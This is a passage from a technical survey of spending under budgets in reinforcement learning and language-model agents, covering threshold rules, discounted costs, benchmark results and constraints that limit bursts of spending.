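Under a pathwise budget, the threshold for spending depends on the time and budget left. In the earlier example, an agent has one unit to spend over ten periods, and every return between 0 and 10 is equally likely. The agent should refuse a return of 8 in the first period, when its threshold is 8.50, but accept it with five periods to follow, when its threshold is 7.75. A policy that takes only the return as input must accept 8 with the same probability in both periods.

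Suppose the environment blocks further spending once the unit is gone. The best fixed threshold is about 7.25, and the agent earns 8.28 on average instead of 8.61. In the earlier example, where the return is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 1, the best fixed-threshold policy always waits for a 10. It earns 6.51 on average instead of 6.86 and leaves its unit unspent in 35% of runs. Both losses are about 5% or less, but the policy no longer lowers its threshold as the deadline approaches.

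If the environment does not block spending, the policy has no way to stop after its first purchase. A policy that might spend in a situation that can recur could therefore exceed the limit, so under a strict pathwise budget the agent cannot spend at all.

These results depend on what a policy can infer from its inputs as well as on the inputs themselves. For example, a robot's position may reveal roughly how long it has been moving, and a policy that has memory of its past actions and receives each cost can track its total spending. A researcher testing whether a policy saves should therefore check for such indirect clues to the budget and the time.

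### Discounted costs

Suppose that a designer limits the discounted total Σ γᵗcₜ to B. If w units are left at step t, the agent can incur w/γᵗ units of raw cost at that step. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues track this amount, z, which starts at B and follows

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ.

Dividing by γ makes unspent budget grow. With γ = 0.99, unspent budget that covers one unit of raw cost at the start covers 2.7 units after 100 steps and 7.5 after 200.

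The growth matters when a designer converts a limit on unsafe steps into a discounted one. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) does this by dividing the permitted share of unsafe steps by 1 − γ. A limit of 10% becomes 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The conversion assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly, but the limit does not make the agent spread them. These are the most unsafe steps that fit within a discounted budget of 10 in an episode of 1,000 steps:

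| Timing | Unsafe steps | Share of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 10 | 1% |
| Spread evenly | About 100 | 10% |
| All at the end, from step 230 | 770 | 77% |

After 230 safe steps, the agent can behave unsafely at every later step without exceeding the limit on discounted cost. Yu and colleagues likewise note that such a limit need not enforce the corresponding limit on long-run average cost.

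Whether the agent has a reason to wait depends on how the designer discounts rewards. The survey by Wachi and colleagues gives rewards and costs separate discount factors, γᵣ and γ_c. If a unit of raw cost at step t earns a raw return of r, its discounted reward is γᵣᵗr and it uses γ_cᵗ units of budget. The agent should spend when

r > λ(γ_c/γᵣ)ᵗ.

If the two discount factors are equal, the threshold is constant and discounting gives the agent no reason to wait or to avoid waiting. Raw costs may still be far higher if the best opportunities come late. If the designer discounts costs faster than rewards, the threshold falls over time and spending moves later. For example, with γ_c = 0.99 and no discounting of rewards, a threshold that starts at 10 falls to 3.7 after 100 steps and 1.3 after 200. If the designer discounts rewards faster, the threshold rises and spending moves earlier.

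A policy can follow a changing threshold only if it can observe time. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that, when the discount factors differ, some optimal policy varies with time at first and follows a fixed, deterministic rule from some step onwards. The criterion with the smaller discount factor eventually has almost no weight. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for computing an optimal policy when the budget and the objective have different factors.

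In an extreme case, an agent can postpone a cost indefinitely. The agent in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) must eventually reach a target while minimizing the discounted cost on the way. However long it waits before leaving its current state, waiting longer would lower that cost, so no optimal policy exists.

In practice, designers often mix discounted and raw costs. Tetteh and Fleming train value functions on discounted costs but evaluate policies by raw totals over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Some methods also adjust the multiplier λ according to recent raw totals, which keeps the budget itself from growing, but the value functions still give less weight to later costs.

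### Four testable predictions

The theory makes the following predictions about a well-trained policy that has only just enough budget to make the limit matter.

| Prediction | Conditions | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The policy takes a costly action almost always when its return is above a cutoff and almost never when it is below | Expected budget, equal discounting, and a policy that observes the full state | Plot the probability of the action against its estimated return |
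| Costs are concentrated in the few states and episodes with the highest returns | The same conditions, with returns that differ widely and episodes that can absorb large costs | Compare the reward gained per unit of cost in cheap and expensive episodes |
| The policy spends more readily when it has more budget left | Pathwise budget, known remaining budget, and opportunities that need similar amounts | Give the policy the same state and time with different budgets |
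| The policy accepts lower returns as the deadline approaches | Pathwise budget, known time and remaining budget, and no later use for unspent budget | Give the policy the same state and budget with different times remaining |

Finding most of the cost in a few episodes is not enough to confirm the second prediction, because a clumsy robot that sometimes gets stuck in a hazard will produce the same pattern. The theory applies only if those episodes earn more reward per unit of cost than the agent could have earned by spending the budget elsewhere. Testing this requires an estimate of what the robot would have earned by avoiding the hazard.

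The third prediction reverses when the limit is on expected cost. Changing the displayed budget should then not change the best action, because the price is the same in every run. This provides a useful check, since a policy that responds to the change has learned something other than the solution to the linear program, although it may do equally well on average.

The timing of spending needs more careful interpretation, since spending can rise or fall near the end for other reasons. Faster discounting of costs moves spending later even without a deadline. If the reward arrives after the cost, spending should stop shortly before the end, as it did for the firm that earned money from goodwill every week. Similarly, a robot gains nothing from a shortcut through a hazard if the episode ends before it reaches its goal.

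An entropy bonus replaces the sharp cutoff with the smooth curve derived earlier, so the policy randomises in many states and spreads its costs more widely. It can still respond to the remaining budget and the deadline, but more gradually. Testing the policy with only its most likely actions hides the randomness and can change the total. In the six-period example with τ = 1, spending is the most likely action in only two periods, so the policy would spend 2 instead of its expected 2.5.

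Imperfect training can make all four predictions fail. A state that appears in one episode in 100 provides few examples, and a neural network may treat it like the more common states around it. Adjusting the price can also leave the agent over the limit. If the expected budget in the rare-state example were 0.5, the agent would spend 1 on average at a price slightly below 3 and nothing at a price above 3. Only a policy that randomises or spends part of the possible amount would spend exactly 0.5 on average. If training alternates between the two extremes, average spending over time may meet the limit even though the final policy does not. Tetteh and Fleming note that, with neural networks, this kind of price adjustment does not guarantee that the agent meets even the mean limit.

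When the limit does not bind, the price is zero. The agent then takes every action that increases reward, whatever its cost, and has no reason to save budget or respond to how much remains. Its costs may still be uneven, because unsafe actions help more in some states than in others. A researcher can check whether a limit on expected cost binds by lowering it slightly and retraining the policy. If the best achievable reward does not fall, the original limit was not restricting the agent.

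## How trained agents have been seen to use budgets

Experiments with trained agents mostly record how much an agent spends in total and how often it exceeds its limit. These figures can show whether an agent responds to the size of its budget, but they show little about when it spends, because an agent that spends at a steady rate can have the same total as one that always spends either nothing or the maximum.

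### Extreme actions without a budget

The clearest sign of bang-bang behaviour in trained agents comes from robot-control tasks without a cumulative budget. Policies for these tasks usually draw each motor command from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so they can choose any force in the motor's range. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) instead allowed only two commands, full force in either direction. They trained both kinds of policy with four learning algorithms on simulated tasks such as making a cheetah run, and the two-command policies generally did about as well as the Gaussian ones.

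The Gaussian policies also tended toward extreme commands. Seyde and colleagues sorted 1,000 steps of commands by size and found that the policies for a two-legged walker and a four-legged runner consistently chose full force. To check whether the two-command policies did well only because they explored more during training, the researchers trained some of them to imitate a finished Gaussian policy. These policies did well on every task except the walking humanoid, whose reward included a penalty for large commands.

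Their explanation is Pontryagin's principle, which favours extreme commands when the reward depends only on the state. A cost on commands changes the answer:

| Cost of a command | Best command |
|---|---|
| None | Full force in one direction or the other |
| Proportional to its size | Full force or nothing |
| Proportional to the square of its size | Usually something in between |

The middle row is the threshold rule, with a price set by the designer instead of by a budget.

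The experiments supported this. In one task, the policy had to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it, and the reward penalised large commands. The Gaussian policy swung the pole up with extreme commands and then balanced it with commands close to zero. The two-command policy also balanced it, but scored lower because it could not push gently. Such penalties also made Gaussian policies explore less, so using them to prevent bang-bang behaviour may make training harder.

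These results support the general argument that linear objectives lead to extreme actions. They cannot test the four predictions about budgets, because using full force on one step does not reduce the force available to the agent on the next.

### How often and by how much agents overspend

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did impose a cumulative budget. Their agents have fixed weights and adapt to a new task using the record of what they have done so far. At every step the agent receives its remaining budget as an input. The tasks are a grid world with hidden obstacles, two navigation tasks in which the agent can sense a hazard only by touching it, and two running tasks with a hidden speed limit.

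They compared three methods. Safe AD learns by imitating a teacher. A-Lag starts from the same kind of policy and makes an action less likely when its predicted cost is high, by a factor of exp(−λ × predicted cost). This is the formula derived earlier for an agent that pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy. A-Lag raises λ after an episode that exceeds the budget and lowers it, if it is above zero, after one that costs less. The third method, CDT, learns from recorded data and takes a target reward and a budget as inputs. Here are the results for a four-legged runner:

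| Method | Episodes over budget | Average overrun in those episodes | Average overrun over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lag | 18.4% | About 12 | About 2.2 |
| Safe AD | 35.6% | About 6 | About 2.2 |
| CDT | 36.4% | About 111 | 40.5 |

A-Lag and Safe AD had the same average overrun, but A-Lag exceeded the budget half as often and by twice as much each time. Safe AD and CDT exceeded it about equally often, but CDT's overruns were about 18 times as large. On the other running task, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD but exceeded its budget more often, in 15.8% of episodes versus 12.3%. Ranking these two methods by mean cost would therefore give the wrong order for a pathwise budget.

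These agents observe their remaining budget, so they could be used to test the third prediction, that a policy spends more readily when it has more budget left. The published evidence is indirect. Kwon and colleagues trained some agents on records in which the teacher always started with the largest budget, and others on records with varied budgets. In the grid world, training on the varied records reduced the share of episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points for Safe AD and 9.7 for A-Lag. In the other tasks, costs rose in some cases and fell in others.

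The agents learned by copying the teacher, whose own rules made it explore more when it had more budget, so even a clear response to the remaining budget would not show that the agents had discovered the optimal rule. A-Lag's multiplier stays fixed within an episode, so it cannot produce this response.

In both running tasks, costs fell sharply after the first episode, presumably because the agent had learned the speed limit. The agent thus concentrated cost in one episode to gain information, as in a bandit problem, rather than to earn high returns.

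### Cost during training and cost within an episode

Learning can also produce a burst of cost over the whole of training. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe-learning methods in *CRAX* on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. They trained each method for 500 million steps, usually in ten runs, and tested the final policies on 128 episodes.

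On a task where a humanoid must run without breaking a speed limit, the method P3O exceeded its budget by an average of more than 25 per episode over the whole of training, although its final policy stayed within the budget. Three of the four methods in this comparison followed that pattern on this task.

A graph of cost against training time would therefore show a large early burst. This burst is not evidence for or against the bang-bang prediction, which is about when a trained policy incurs cost within an episode. The limit of 25 applies to each policy's expected cost per episode, not to the total cost over training.

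Tomilin and colleagues show some costs within an episode by drawing a robot's path and marking the steps that incur cost. In one task, the robot earns reward for circling a point at a set distance, but part of that circle lies outside the permitted area. A policy trained without a cost limit circled outside the area for the whole episode. A policy trained with a limit followed a tighter circle inside the area and briefly touched one hazard. In another task, the policy trained without a limit drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while the one trained with a limit went around most of them and reached 31. Crossing hazards evidently gained little in that case. Each drawing covers a single episode, so the behavior it shows may not be typical.

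Changing the cost limit is a better test of the theory. One experiment used PPO-Lagrangian, a method that adjusts a price on cost, to train policies under limits of 15, 25 and 35. Reward fell much more when the limit dropped from 25 to 15 than it rose when the limit increased from 25 to 35. The linear program predicts this, because the shadow price falls as the limit rises. However, an agent that spreads its spending because of diminishing returns would show the same pattern.

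Some agents left most of their budget unused. On two tasks with a budget of 25, SAC-Lagrangian finished with average costs of 5.4 and 0.4, while PPO-Lagrangian used most of the budget and earned more reward. Using more of the budget would therefore probably have increased SAC-Lagrangian's reward, although the two methods also differ in other ways. On two other tasks at the easiest level, even a policy trained without any limit had a cost below 25. The limit did not bind there, so the theory predicts unspent budget.

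Testing the third prediction requires policies that see their remaining budget, and the benchmark includes a version of Sauté RL, whose policies do. But it met the limit in only 6 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, compared with 23 for PPO-Lagrangian, and on most tasks it behaved much like a policy with no limit. These failures show that the method is hard to train, but they don't show how a policy that had learned to stay within its budget would ration it.

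### Estimating what a task will cost

An agent that saves budget for later needs to know roughly how much it will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well five language models available in the spring of 2026 could estimate this. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions by searching, fixing software bugs and managing a simulated warehouse. They first recorded complete runs without a budget constraint, then replayed each run to the model that had produced it, pausing after every turn to ask how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or report that it could not finish within the limit.

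In all 20 combinations of five models and four tasks, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. A model's success at a task was a poor guide to the accuracy of its cost estimates. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered more questions correctly than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% versus 71.1%), but its estimated ranges contained the true cost less often (23.1% versus 36.5%).

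The models also predicted failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the first prediction of failure would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

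Both errors would lead to poor allocation. An agent that underestimates its later needs will undervalue its remaining budget and spend too much now. An agent that does not recognise a hopeless task will keep spending tokens on it for no return. But the recorded agents were not rationing anything, so these results measure estimation rather than allocation and do not directly test any of the four predictions.

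Training improved predictions of success or failure more than estimates of cost. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the box-pushing puzzle. Imitating correct answers raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. After further reinforcement learning, the cost ranges it predicted still missed the true cost about half the time.

### Responding to a stated budget

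Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, did limit what agents could spend. Their agents answered difficult research questions with two tools, one to search the web and one to open a page, and each tool had its own limit on calls per question. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Limit for each tool | Agent sees remaining budget | Searches | Pages opened | Correct answers |
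|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% |
| 30 | No | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% |
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% |
| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added only half a search per question. With 100 calls of each kind available, the agent used 14% of its searches and 1% of its page visits. Prompting the agent to continue after it had proposed an answer improved its accuracy, so the unused calls had some value.

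Showing agents their remaining budget raised accuracy for all three models tested. With the display and a limit of 10, Gemini did about as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no display. But Liu and colleagues also gave the agent advice on how to use tools at different budget levels and told it to make the best use of its resources. The advice may have mattered more than the numbers, so the result does not clearly support the third prediction. The reported averages also combine all the steps in a run, so we can't tell from them whether agents searched in bursts.

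In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to work within budgets. They mainly used tasks that involve writing code to operate simulated phone apps. Before every turn, the agent saw its total and remaining budget, measured in turns, tokens or app calls. Before this training, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within a limit of 36 turns, and the smaller one 19%. Training on success alone helped, but the agents still often overspent. The best budget-dependent reward improved both the success rate within budget and the share of runs that stayed within budget.

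Three of the agents trained on budget-dependent rewards made more app calls per turn when they had fewer turns. They made about 1.9 calls per turn with 10 turns available and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. An agent trained on success alone made about one call per turn at every budget, although it had received the same advice to combine calls. So the agents seem to have learned from the training reward that a turn is worth more when fewer are available.

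Agents with larger stated budgets also generally used more turns and tokens, especially on hard tasks. Their use of app calls depended mostly on difficulty and hardly changed with the budget. These comparisons come close to testing the third prediction, but they vary the total budget for a task, whereas the prediction concerns the amount left at one point in the task.

The design also could not test the second prediction, that token use is concentrated in the episodes with the highest returns. Each task had its own budget, so an agent could not save tokens on an unpromising task and spend them on a better one. Lamb and colleagues deliberately prevented pooling across budget sizes as well. Under a single limit for all sizes, a policy could exceed the tight budgets and compensate by underspending the generous ones, so two of their rewards use a separate learned penalty weight for each size.

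Some of the rewards were the same whether an agent overspent by one token or a thousand, so an agent that had already exceeded its budget had no direct incentive to stop. Agents trained on two of these rewards still generally had fairly small overruns.

### Waiting for better uses

*ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) presents the benchmark that comes closest to the saving problem. An agent receives 60 number problems from eight families, one at a time, and may build at most three tools. A tool earns a point for the current problem and for every later one in the same family. Three common families supply 85% of the problems and five rare ones supply the rest, but the agent is not told this. A tool cannot be divided, so every purchase is all or nothing by design. The benchmark tests whether the agent waits to find out which families are common.

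Wang and Xu ran four versions with the same 24 sequences. In the first, the problems are coloured balls, and the agent only chooses whether to keep a colour. In the second, it sees real problems and claims a family without writing code. In the third, it must supply code, but whether the code works doesn't affect the score. In the fourth, it has to write working scripts. The table shows the share of each model's tool purchases that it made the first time it saw a family.

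| Model | Coloured balls | Claim only | Code required | Working script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

On these sequences, an agent that waits for a family to appear twice before buying earns 43.0 points on average, while one that buys at first sight earns 34.6. But the sequences favour waiting, because each has a rare family among its first three problems. Wang and Xu calculate that an agent that considers all mixtures of families equally likely would expect 37.0 points from waiting and 36.7 from buying at first sight. So buying at first sight is not an obvious mistake for an agent that doesn't know how the sequences were designed.

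The contrast between versions is stronger evidence. Given the same sequence, the same model usually waits when choosing balls but almost never waits when it has to write scripts. GPT-5.4-mini's figure for the last version deserves less weight, because the model wrote no script in 13 of its 24 sessions.

When the models wrote scripts, they spent on whichever families appeared first, in a short burst at the start of the session. This looks like all-or-nothing spending but gives up the option value of keeping budget for later, so a burst alone is poor evidence that an agent is following the optimal plan.

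Another experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 varied the number of tools and charged points for each one. The charge works like a shadow price that the agent can see. The table gives the share of first appearances on which the model bought a tool.

| Tools allowed | Balls, no charge | Balls, charge 10 | Balls, charge 24 | Code, no charge | Code, charge 10 | Code, charge 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
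| 1 | 14.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 16.5% | 5.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

In the version with balls, the model bought less readily when the charge for tools was higher. Without a charge, it bought more readily when it was allowed more tools. Both responses fit a threshold rule, and the second is the closest these experiments come to the moving threshold in the third prediction. The model's threshold was still too low. With three tools and a charge of 24, it lost 33.4 points on average, a loss it could have avoided by buying nothing. In the version that required code, neither the charge nor the budget made much difference.

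The experiment is a limited test of the prediction because it used only one model and varied the budget at the start of a session instead of comparing decisions made with different amounts left.

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to wait, at least in a simple setting. Wang and Xu trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on the ball game, and the share of its purchases made at first sight fell from 74% to 6%. The new behaviour carried over to coins and arrows but not to number problems, where the trained model waited no longer than before.

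### A test of when agents spend

None of these experiments reports what share of an episode's cost comes from its costliest steps under a binding budget, or how an agent's cutoff for spending changes as its budget runs down. A researcher with a simulator that can save and restore its state could measure both.

For the first measurement, the researcher would record the cost of every step and calculate what share of the total falls in the 5% of steps with the highest cost. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, the rate cap is 1 and the budget is 200. An agent that spends evenly incurs 5% of its cost in the top 50 steps. A bang-bang agent spends 1 per step for 200 steps, so its share is 50/200, or 25%. No policy that uses the whole budget can have a higher share, so the researcher should compare the result with 25%, not 100%.

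This measure fails when the budget is very small. With a budget of 25 and a cost of either 0 or 1 per step, all the cost falls in at most 2.5% of the steps, however the agent times it. The researcher could instead divide the episode into 20 blocks of 50 steps and find the share of cost in the costliest block. That share would be about 15% on average if the agent incurred its 25 units at random times, and 100% if it incurred them in one burst within a block. Under an expected budget, the researcher should also measure the share of cost in the costliest 5% of episodes, since the optimal policy may incur cost only in rare episodes.

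The second measurement shows whether the agent has chosen the right moments, by offering it known returns. In the earlier example with ten periods and returns spread evenly between 0 and 10, the optimal thresholds under a pathwise budget are already known. They give different answers to the same offer:

| Units left | Periods to follow | Optimal threshold | Offered a return of 8 | Offered a return of 7 |
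|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.50 | Wait | Wait |
| 2 | 9 | 7.57 | Spend | Wait |
| 3 | 9 | 6.69 | Spend | Spend |
| 1 | 5 | 7.75 | Spend | Wait |

An agent with a fixed cutoff would give the same answer throughout each of the last two columns. An agent that paces itself might respond to the budget and the time left, but it would treat returns of 7 and 8 alike. Only an agent with a moving threshold would produce the pattern in the table. With 100 trials of each case, the standard error of the estimated probability of spending would be at most 5 percentage points.

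A trained policy will probably switch less sharply between not spending and spending than the table does. The researcher could offer the agent many returns and plot its probability of spending against the return, separately for each budget and time. The return at which the agent spends with probability one half estimates its threshold, and the steepness of the curve shows how close the policy is to all or nothing.

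In a realistic task, nobody knows the returns in advance, but a researcher could estimate them by restoring the same state many times, forcing the costly action in half of the copies and blocking it in the rest. The return on that action is the extra reward divided by the extra cost. Any runtime shield that blocks unsafe actions should be off during the test, because it would add its own cutoff. For language models, the researcher should run the test both as an abstract game and inside a real task, since the models in Wang and Xu's experiments waited in only one of these settings.

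## Constraints that limit bursts of spending

A budget limits how much an agent spends but not when, so a designer who objects to bursts has to add another constraint. If the agent's best plan already satisfies the new constraint, the payoff stays the same. Otherwise the payoff usually falls, and whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how harm grows with spending.

### When bursts do harm

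Suppose an agent spends 10 units of its budget over ten steps. If harm is proportional to spending, timing makes no difference and a limit on the total is enough. Money usually works this way, since a firm that spends ten dollars at once is no poorer than one that spends them one at a time. If harm rises faster than spending, a burst does more damage than steady spending with the same total. When the harm in each step is the square of the amount spent, the agent does 10 units of harm by spending 1 in every step, 50 by spending 5 in each of two steps, and 100 by spending all 10 in one.

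If harm rises more slowly than cost, bursts are better than steady spending. For example, closing a road for one whole day may disrupt traffic less than closing it for an hour on each of 24 days.

Harm can also depend on spending across several steps. Suppose a motor warms by one degree per unit spent and loses half its extra heat between steps. Spending 1 in every step warms it by at most 2 degrees. Spending 5 in each of two steps warms it by 7.5 degrees if the steps are consecutive, but by only about 5 if they are far apart. A limit on single steps would allow both cases or forbid both, so the motor also needs a limit that covers neighbouring steps.

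### Lower caps

The table shows how several constraints change the best plan in the six-period example, which has returns of 9, 4, 7, 2, 5 and 1 and a budget of 2.5.

| Added constraint | Spending in periods 1 to 6 | Payoff | Most spent in three consecutive periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cap of 1) | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0 | 18.5 | 2 |
| At most 1.5 in any three consecutive periods | 1, 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 0 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
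| Penalty of 5u² in each period | 0.85, 0.35, 0.65, 0.15, 0.45, 0.05 | 16.2 before the penalty | 1.85 |
| Total so far at most 0.417 per elapsed period | 0.42, 0, 0.83, 0, 0.83, 0.42 | 14.17 | 1.67 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Equal spending | 0.42 in every period | 11.67 | 1.25 |

Lowering the cap from 1 to 0.5 cuts the payoff from 18.5 to 13.5. The plan is still all or nothing, because the agent spends at the new cap in the five best periods and nothing in the worst. A cap limits the size of a burst but not its length, and here the agent spends less per period but for longer, five periods in a row.

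The payoff falls faster as the cap gets lower. When the cap is just below 1, the agent loses payoff at a rate of 6 per unit of cap, because the money it takes out of the best two periods goes to the third best. Just above 0.417, the rate is 22, because money from the five best periods has to go to the worst. Below 0.417, the agent cannot spend its whole budget.

A cap also reduces the payoff more than necessary when the goal is to limit spending over several periods. The cap of 0.5 keeps spending in any three consecutive periods to at most 1.5, but it lowers the payoff by 5 units. Limiting the three-period total to 1.5 directly lowers it by only 1 unit.

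### Fixed and sliding windows

Many limits cover a fixed window, such as a calendar month, and then reset. Suppose an agent can spend at most 1 unit in each of 20 steps, and at most 3 units in steps 1 to 10 and 3 in steps 11 to 20. Each unit spent returns 10 in steps 8 to 13 and 1 in all other steps. The best plan is to spend 1 unit in each of steps 8 to 13. The agent then spends 6 units in six consecutive steps, twice the limit for a ten-step window, without breaking either limit. It earns 60, the most it could earn with a single budget of 6 for all 20 steps, so the windows neither prevent the burst nor reduce the return.

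At any boundary between windows, a stretch of ten steps can overlap both windows and use up both limits. If Google's monthly limit of $304 applies to calendar months, an advertiser with a daily limit of $20 could spend $300 in the second half of June and $300 in the first half of July.

A sliding window applies the limit to every stretch of ten consecutive steps. Steps 8 to 13 fall within one stretch, so the agent can spend only 3 there. If it spends in steps 8, 9 and 10, it has to wait until step 18 to spend again. It can still spend 6 in total, but earns only 33. A designer could instead keep the fixed windows and halve their limits to 1.5, which would also prevent the agent from spending more than 3 in any ten steps. But the agent would then spend only 3 in total and earn 30.

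An agent needs to track how much it spent in each of the last w − 1 steps to obey a spending limit over a sliding window of w steps. The total spent so far is not enough, because it doesn't determine when each unit will leave the window.

Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, study limits of this kind. A window of one round gives a per-period cap, and a window as long as the horizon gives a total budget. They prove that steady spending is optimal under these conditions:

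- Every round offers the same reward for the same spending, with constant or diminishing returns.
- The average of any permitted windows is also permitted.
- A permitted window stays permitted if its first action moves to the end.
- The horizon is a whole number of windows.

The proof divides the horizon into blocks of w rounds. By the third condition, every rotation of a permitted block is permitted. The average of all the rotations is a block of steady spending, which is therefore also permitted. With constant or diminishing returns, this steady block earns at least as much as the original. The agent can then spend the best block's average amount in every round.

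This result does not rule out bursts. If returns are constant, a plan with bursts may earn as much as the steady one, and it may earn more if the horizon is not a whole number of windows. Suppose there are 13 rounds, each with a return of 1, and the agent may spend at most 3 in any ten consecutive rounds. Spending 0.3 in every round earns 3.9, but spending 1 in each of the first three and last three rounds earns 6. If returns vary, the result's first condition fails, as in the 20-step example.

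How much a window limit reduces reward depends on how often it binds. In one of Hosseini and colleagues' tests, the limit stopped a system from recommending the same category of video too often. A method that ignored the limit broke it about 4,200 times in 5,000 rounds and earned an average reward of 0.498, while two methods that obeyed it earned 0.484 and 0.488. In another test, the agent sent each query to one of several language models, with a limit on the total cost of any five consecutive queries. Ignoring this limit broke it only 68 times in 5,000 rounds and brought no measurable gain, so this test gives little evidence of how much a tight window reduces reward.

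### Limits that hold at every moment

Some resources arrive gradually, and the agent cannot spend them before they arrive. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks*, give the example of a satellite whose solar panels produce c units of energy per round. If S(t) is the energy used by the end of round t, the satellite needs

S(t) ≤ ct in every round.

The slack at time t is ct − S(t), which is the charge in the battery. The same condition applies to a factory that makes goods at a steady rate and can sell only what it has already made.

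At the last round, the condition is an ordinary budget of cT. The conditions at earlier rounds only add restrictions, so the best payoff can be no higher than with the total budget alone. The loss depends on when the high returns come. In the six-period example, the highest return comes first, when only 0.417 units are available, and the payoff falls from 18.5 to 14.17. If the same returns came in reverse order, the original plan would meet the limit in every round and still earn 18.5.

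The cumulative budget allows a burst of spending only after the agent has built up slack by underspending. With a supply of c = 0.5 per round and a spending cap of 1 per round, an agent that spends nothing for 100 rounds builds up 50 units of slack. It can then spend at the cap for the next 100 rounds, because new supply covers half of each round's spending. A maximum on slack, like a battery's maximum charge, would shorten the burst. If the agent could store only 10 units, it could spend at the cap for 20 rounds. Computer networks often use this kind of limit, called a token bucket, to control bursts of traffic.

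An agent that is still learning the costs has a further reason to keep some budget in reserve. In Elumar and colleagues' model, a round can cost up to 1, so their algorithm skips any round in which a cost of 1 would break the limit. An agent that always spends close to the limit has to skip often, so the algorithm keeps a reserve. This reserve grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it becomes a negligible share of the budget. In a simulation of 2.5 million rounds, the algorithm earned more than an existing bandit algorithm with skipping added, but only after about 1.4 million rounds.

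The word "anytime" has other meanings in this literature. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it means that no run may exceed a fixed total at any step. If costs are never negative, a run that ends within the total never exceeded it, so this is a pathwise budget, and the agent can spend everything at the start. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) applies a cumulative limit in every round, which it describes as stricter than a limit on the final total and looser than a limit on each action.

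### Penalties on large single costs

A designer can also penalize large spending in a period without forbidding it. Suppose the agent in the six-period example incurs a penalty of 5u² for spending u in a period. The penalty is 5 for spending a whole unit in one period, but only 2.5 in total for spending half a unit in each of two periods. The agent therefore does better by splitting its spending unless the returns in the two periods differ too much.

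Under the best plan, r − 10u equals 0.5 in every period. The agent spends 0.85 in the period with return 9 and 0.05 in the period with return 1. This plan is worth 8.73 after the penalty, compared with 7.25 for the original all-or-nothing plan and 6.46 for equal spending. Before the penalty is counted, the agent gives up 2.3 units of payoff to avoid large penalties in single periods.

However, the penalty applies to each period separately. The agent still spends 1.85 in the first three periods, nearly as much as under the original plan. If harm builds up over several periods, as with the motor, the designer has to penalise total spending over a window instead.

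Curved penalties can also form part of a hard limit. In one example, Hosseini and colleagues cap the sum of the exponentials of the actions in a window. Costs of 1, 1 and 1 give a sum of about 8.2, while costs of 3, 0 and 0 give about 22.1. A cap of 10 would therefore allow the first pattern and forbid the second, although both total 3.

### Allowances based on the remaining budget

Another approach is to recalculate the cap as the agent spends. Tomashevskiy does this with a runtime filter called the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, which checks each action that a trained policy proposes. Its basic allowance is

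remaining budget ÷ remaining steps.

If the predicted cost of an action is above the allowance, the shield replaces the action with a safer one. With a budget of 10 for 10 steps, the agent may spend at most 1 in the first step. This prevents the agent from spending the whole budget early, which the method of Brahmanage and Kumar allows because it requires only that the remaining budget can cover the lowest achievable future cost.

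But the rule does not prevent a late burst. If the agent spends nothing for eight steps, it still has all 10 units for the last two, so its allowance rises from 1 to 5 units per step. If the harm in each step is the square of the amount spent, using the full allowance in both steps does 50 units of harm, five times as much as spending 1 unit in every step.

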